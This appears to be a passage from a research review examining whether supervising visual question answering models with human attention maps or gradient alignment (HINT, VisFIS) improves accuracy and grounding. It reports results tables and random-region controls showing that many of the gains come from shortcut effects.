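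On the validation pairs, the predicted maps had a rank correlation of 0.668 with human maps, compared with 0.623 between two people's maps. A map that captures only what people's maps share can agree with each of them more than they agree with each other. Training on squared distance favours such a map, because the prediction with the smallest expected error is the average of people's maps. Suppose one worker ranks four regions as head, body, sofa, wall, and another ranks them as body, head, wall, sofa. Their rank correlation is 0.6, but a predicted order of head, body, wall, sofa has a correlation of 0.8 with each of them. The network's higher score therefore shows that it predicts a typical map well, not that its maps are more human than a person's. It has probably also learned people's bias towards the centre of the image, since a central blob alone scores 0.458.

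Qiao and colleagues then generated maps for every question in VQA v2.0 and used them to supervise a VQA model. Accuracy rose from 61.55% to 61.66% in a version with one coarse attention map, and from 61.84% to 61.99% in a version with two. They conclude that human-like attention helps. However, gains this small could easily be chance, and they don't report how much accuracy varies between training runs.

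The design also makes the result hard to interpret. According to the equations in the paper, the extra penalty applies to a merged map, while the model computes its answer from the coarse maps. The merging network could therefore learn to produce human-like maps without much changing the attention used to compute the answer. Merging mattered a lot in the map predictor, as averaging the three coarse maps scored only 0.411. Qiao and colleagues show examples of improved attention but do not report the supervised VQA model's correlation with human attention maps.

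### Closer agreement without better answers

Zhang, Niebles and Soto (2018), in *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Visual Grounding from Attention Supervision Mining*, did measure both. They supervised attention using the boxes and descriptions that come with Visual Genome's photographs instead of human attention maps. For the question "What are the people doing?" and the answer "Talking", a program looks for a description with matching words and takes its box as the target. This produced targets for about 700,000 of a million questions. They used VQA-HAT only to test the result.

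They reduced the weight of the map penalty during training:

$$\lambda(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{t_{\max}}\right)$$

The weight falls from 1 at the start of training to 0.5 halfway through and 0 at the end, so the model finishes by learning only to answer. The table shows the effect on three VQA models, and the result for one of them when the weight stayed at 1.

| Model | Correlation with VQA-HAT, before | After | Accuracy, before | After |
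|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCB | 0.276 | 0.517 | 62.27% | 62.24% |
| MCB, weight fixed at 1 | 0.276 | 0.580 | 62.27% | 60.51% |
| MFB | 0.276 | 0.416 | 65.22% | 65.36% |
| MFH | 0.354 | 0.483 | 66.17% | 66.31% |

MCB's agreement with human maps nearly doubled while its accuracy stayed the same. With the fixed weight, agreement rose further and accuracy fell by 1.76 points, which the paper rounds to 2%. Zhang and colleagues found that the map penalty dominated the last stage of training. The drop therefore shows that a model can get better at imitating human maps while getting worse at answering, but not that human-like attention is harmful.

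The fixed-weight model is also a counterexample to the trend across models. Its correlation of 0.580 is far above ViLBERT's 0.434, but its accuracy on VQA v2.0 is about ten points lower.

### Supervising gradients instead of attention

Selvaraju points out that a model can attend to the right region and still answer from patterns in the language, which could explain such results. The paper on HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning) attributes this to the layers after the attention, which can ignore its weights. In UpDown, the model used for these experiments, the effect of hiding each region had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with attention weights, compared with 0.48 for gradients.

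HINT therefore applies the penalty to gradients. Like Grad-CAM, it measures how strongly the correct answer's score depends on each part of the input, here each region proposal. It ranks the regions by these gradients, compares the ranking with the human one, and penalises each pair in the wrong order by the difference between their gradients. For instance, if people used the racket more than the crowd, but the gradients for "tennis" are 0.2 for the racket and 0.5 for the crowd, the penalty is 0.3. Gradients depend on the whole network, so reducing the penalty changes the later layers too.

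The human maps came from VQA-HAT and covered 40,554 question-image pairs, about 6% of the data. The main test was VQA-CP, which rearranges the VQA questions so that the common answers differ between training and test. For example, "tennis" might be the most frequent answer to "What sport" questions in training, and "volleyball" in the test. A model that relies on which answers were common in training therefore does badly on VQA-CP.

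| Training | VQA-CP | VQA v2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| UpDown | 39.49% | 62.85% |
| With attention supervised | 39.37% | 63.24% |
| With gradients supervised (HINT) | 46.73% | 63.38% |

HINT raised the rank correlation between gradient maps and human maps from -0.09 to 0.18. Its seven-point gain on VQA-CP looked like good evidence that a model answers better when it relies on the regions people use.

The breakdown by answer type is less convincing. Accuracy rose by 22 points on yes-or-no questions, from 45.21% to 67.27%, but fell by about one point on questions with numerical answers. Finding the right objects should matter at least as much for counting as for answering yes or no.

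### The same gain from random regions

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the HINT experiment with the wrong maps. One version rewarded the model for relying on the regions people had left blurred. Others used random importance scores, either fixed or redrawn on each pass through the data. If the gain came from relying on the right regions, these versions should not have produced it.

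| Regions rewarded in training | Correlation with people, VQA-CP | Training accuracy, VQA-CP | Test accuracy, VQA-CP | Accuracy, VQA v2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDown) | 0.011 | 84.0% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| Those people used | 0.102 | 73.9% | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| Those people did not use | -0.005 | 71.2% | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| Random, fixed | 0.051 | 72.0% | 48.1% | 59.5% |
| Random, redrawn | 0.057 | 71.9% | 48.1% | 59.4% |

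All four versions gained about eight points on the VQA-CP test, with no statistically significant differences among them. Only the real maps raised agreement to 0.102, but this did not affect accuracy. A related method supervises gradients with regions taken from written explanations. It also scored about the same with relevant regions (49.1%) as with irrelevant ones (49.2%).

The cause may be that every version made the model less accurate on the questions it had trained on (see the column for training accuracy), which can raise test accuracy on VQA-CP. Suppose 70% of the answers to some yes-or-no questions are "no" in training and 70% are "yes" in the test. A model that always answers "no" scores 70% in training and 30% in the test. If a disruption makes it guess at random instead, it scores 50% on both, gaining 20 points on the test without using the image. In VQA-CP, "no" is in fact more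 common than "yes" in training and less common in the test, which fits the large gain on yes-or-no questions.

Shrestha and colleagues tested this explanation by dropping the maps. They added a penalty that pushes the model's score for every possible answer, right or wrong, towards zero. Applying the penalty to just 1% of the training questions raised VQA-CP accuracy to 48.9%, slightly more than HINT did, while the correlation with human maps fell to -0.105.

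The controls show that HINT's gain on VQA-CP didn't depend on human maps. They are less decisive for VQA v2.0, where HINT scored about two points higher with real maps than with random ones, although all versions scored lower than the model trained without supervision from maps. The related method showed no such advantage for real maps. Selvaraju's small gain on VQA v2.0 came from a different procedure, which also trained on questions without maps. Shrestha and colleagues also saw small gains with that procedure, but they report no random-region control for it.

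### A method that needed the right regions

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) responded in *VisFIS* with a method that passes the random-region test. VisFIS aligns gradients with human maps. It also trains the model to answer correctly when it receives only the relevant regions, to give low-confidence answers when it receives only irrelevant ones, and to give irrelevant regions no importance.

The VisFIS experiments used VQA-HAT questions, split as in VQA-CP so that the mix of answers differed between training and testing. They excluded yes-or-no and number questions, so a model could not improve just by answering "no" less often. Training with VisFIS raised UpDown's accuracy from 28.76% to 31.21%, while using random regions instead of human maps lowered it to 27.51%. HINT scored 27.38%, also below UpDown trained without maps. When the test questions had the same mix of answers as the training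 questions, VisFIS raised accuracy from 37.53% to 38.75%.

The human maps therefore contained something useful, but closer agreement with them may not be what helped. Ying and colleagues measured agreement on CLEVR-XAI, a dataset of computer-generated scenes in which the relevant objects are known exactly. VisFIS was the most accurate version, scoring 43.78% on the rearranged questions against 36.80% for the model with no supervision, but its rank correlation with the relevant regions was lower, at 0.23 against 0.29. The alignment penalty alone raised both measures, to 41.61% and 0.37, so alignment can help.

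Further controls replaced the relevant regions with random ones in one part of the method at a time. Accuracy fell by 4.2 points when the alignment penalty used random regions, and by 7.1 points when the model was trained to answer from random regions only. The second control is rather harsh, because it trains the model to give the right answer from pictures that may not contain the evidence. Still, much of the benefit seems to come from training on edited pictures, which teaches the model what the relevant regions contain.

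Ying and colleagues also found that a map's agreement with the relevant regions predicted correct answers only when the map was faithful to the model. Among the most faithful maps, the model answered correctly about 90% of the time when agreement was highest and about 12.5% of the time when it was lowest. Among unfaithful maps, agreement had almost no relationship with accuracy. A penalty that improves how a map looks without changing what the model uses would therefore probably not improve the model's answers.

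### Hiding the relevant objects

The test by Reich and colleagues described earlier, which they applied to GQA, uses no maps from the model. To pass, a model must give the same answer without the irrelevant objects and a different answer without the relevant ones.

| Model | Accuracy, all objects | Accuracy, irrelevant objects only | Questions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown | 57.99% | 44.32% | 25.44% |
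| UpDown with HINT | 57.95% | 42.98% | 26.03% |
| UpDown with VisFIS | 60.01% | 43.25% | 32.58% |
| OSCAR+ | 69.96% | 50.24% | 26.37% |
| VLR | 57.39% | 35.99% | 36.23% |

HINT hardly changed either accuracy or the pass rate, while VisFIS improved both. But across different designs, more accurate models did not consistently have higher pass rates. OSCAR+, a transformer trained on a large collection of images and text, was the most accurate model but passed for only about a quarter of the questions. VLR, built to retrieve its answers from the objects in the picture, passed most often but was less accurate than UpDown.

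The pass rates probably understate how often models use the right objects. For a question about the colour of a player's shirt, GQA may list only one player as relevant and treat teammates in the same shirt as irrelevant. A model that reads the colour from a teammate then fails the test. A model asked whether a racket is red may also reasonably answer "no" whether it sees a blue racket or no racket.

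Within a single model, answers are more often correct on the questions it passes. On a rearranged version of GQA, UpDown correctly answered about 44% of the questions it passed and 30% of those it failed. When the mix of answers was the same as in training, the figures were 57% and 53%. Relying on the relevant objects seems to matter more when the model can't fall back on answers that were common in training, although some of this difference could arise because the questions it passed were easier.

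Models can still answer many questions in the rearranged datasets by using shortcuts. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, applied the same test to UpDown on rearranged VQA-HAT questions. The model failed the test on about three quarters of the questions it answered correctly. A higher score on such a dataset is therefore weak evidence that a model has started to use the right regions. They also point out that a model can use the right region and still reason wrongly about it.

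### When the evidence is missing from the input

The supervision may also have failed because the models' input often lacked the relevant visual evidence. The detector that supplies their region proposals misses some objects and mislabels others. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) found that the detector correctly identified all the relevant objects for only 30% of the study's GQA training questions. If the detector has labelled a cow as a horse, rewarding the model for relying on that box trains it to use incorrect information.

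They corrected the training data by adding missing objects and fixing wrong labels, then tested UpDown on questions for which the detector had found everything. The table gives results for rearranged questions and the pass rate from the hiding test.

| Supervision | GQA accuracy | GQA pass rate | VQA-HAT accuracy | VQA-HAT pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.54% | 17.35% | 28.56% | 8.37% |
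| Attention | 66.17% | 21.10% | 26.63% | 15.25% |
| HINT | 64.17% | 18.55% | 28.90% | 8.42% |
| VisFIS | 68.84% | 22.32% | 28.62% | 18.73% |

On GQA, all three methods improved accuracy, including the attention supervision that had failed in Selvaraju's experiment. With the uncorrected data, supervising attention had slightly lowered accuracy on the same test questions, from 55.92% to 55.25%. These gains are the best evidence that directing a model to the right regions can improve its answers. However, the experiment had no random-region control, and the regions came from GQA's record of objects, not from human attention maps.

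With human maps, the accuracy benefit disappeared. On VQA-HAT, VisFIS more than doubled the pass rate but left accuracy unchanged. Attention supervision nearly doubled the pass rate, but accuracy fell by about two points. Individual training runs differed from their average by up to two or three points, so a small effect in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

Reich and Schultz warn that VQA-HAT is poorly suited to this experiment. To correct the detector's output, they had to convert each human map into a list of objects, using COCO annotations that cover only 80 kinds of object and no colours or other attributes. For example, if a worker sharpened the sky to show that it was sunny, the annotations had no matching object to add to the list.
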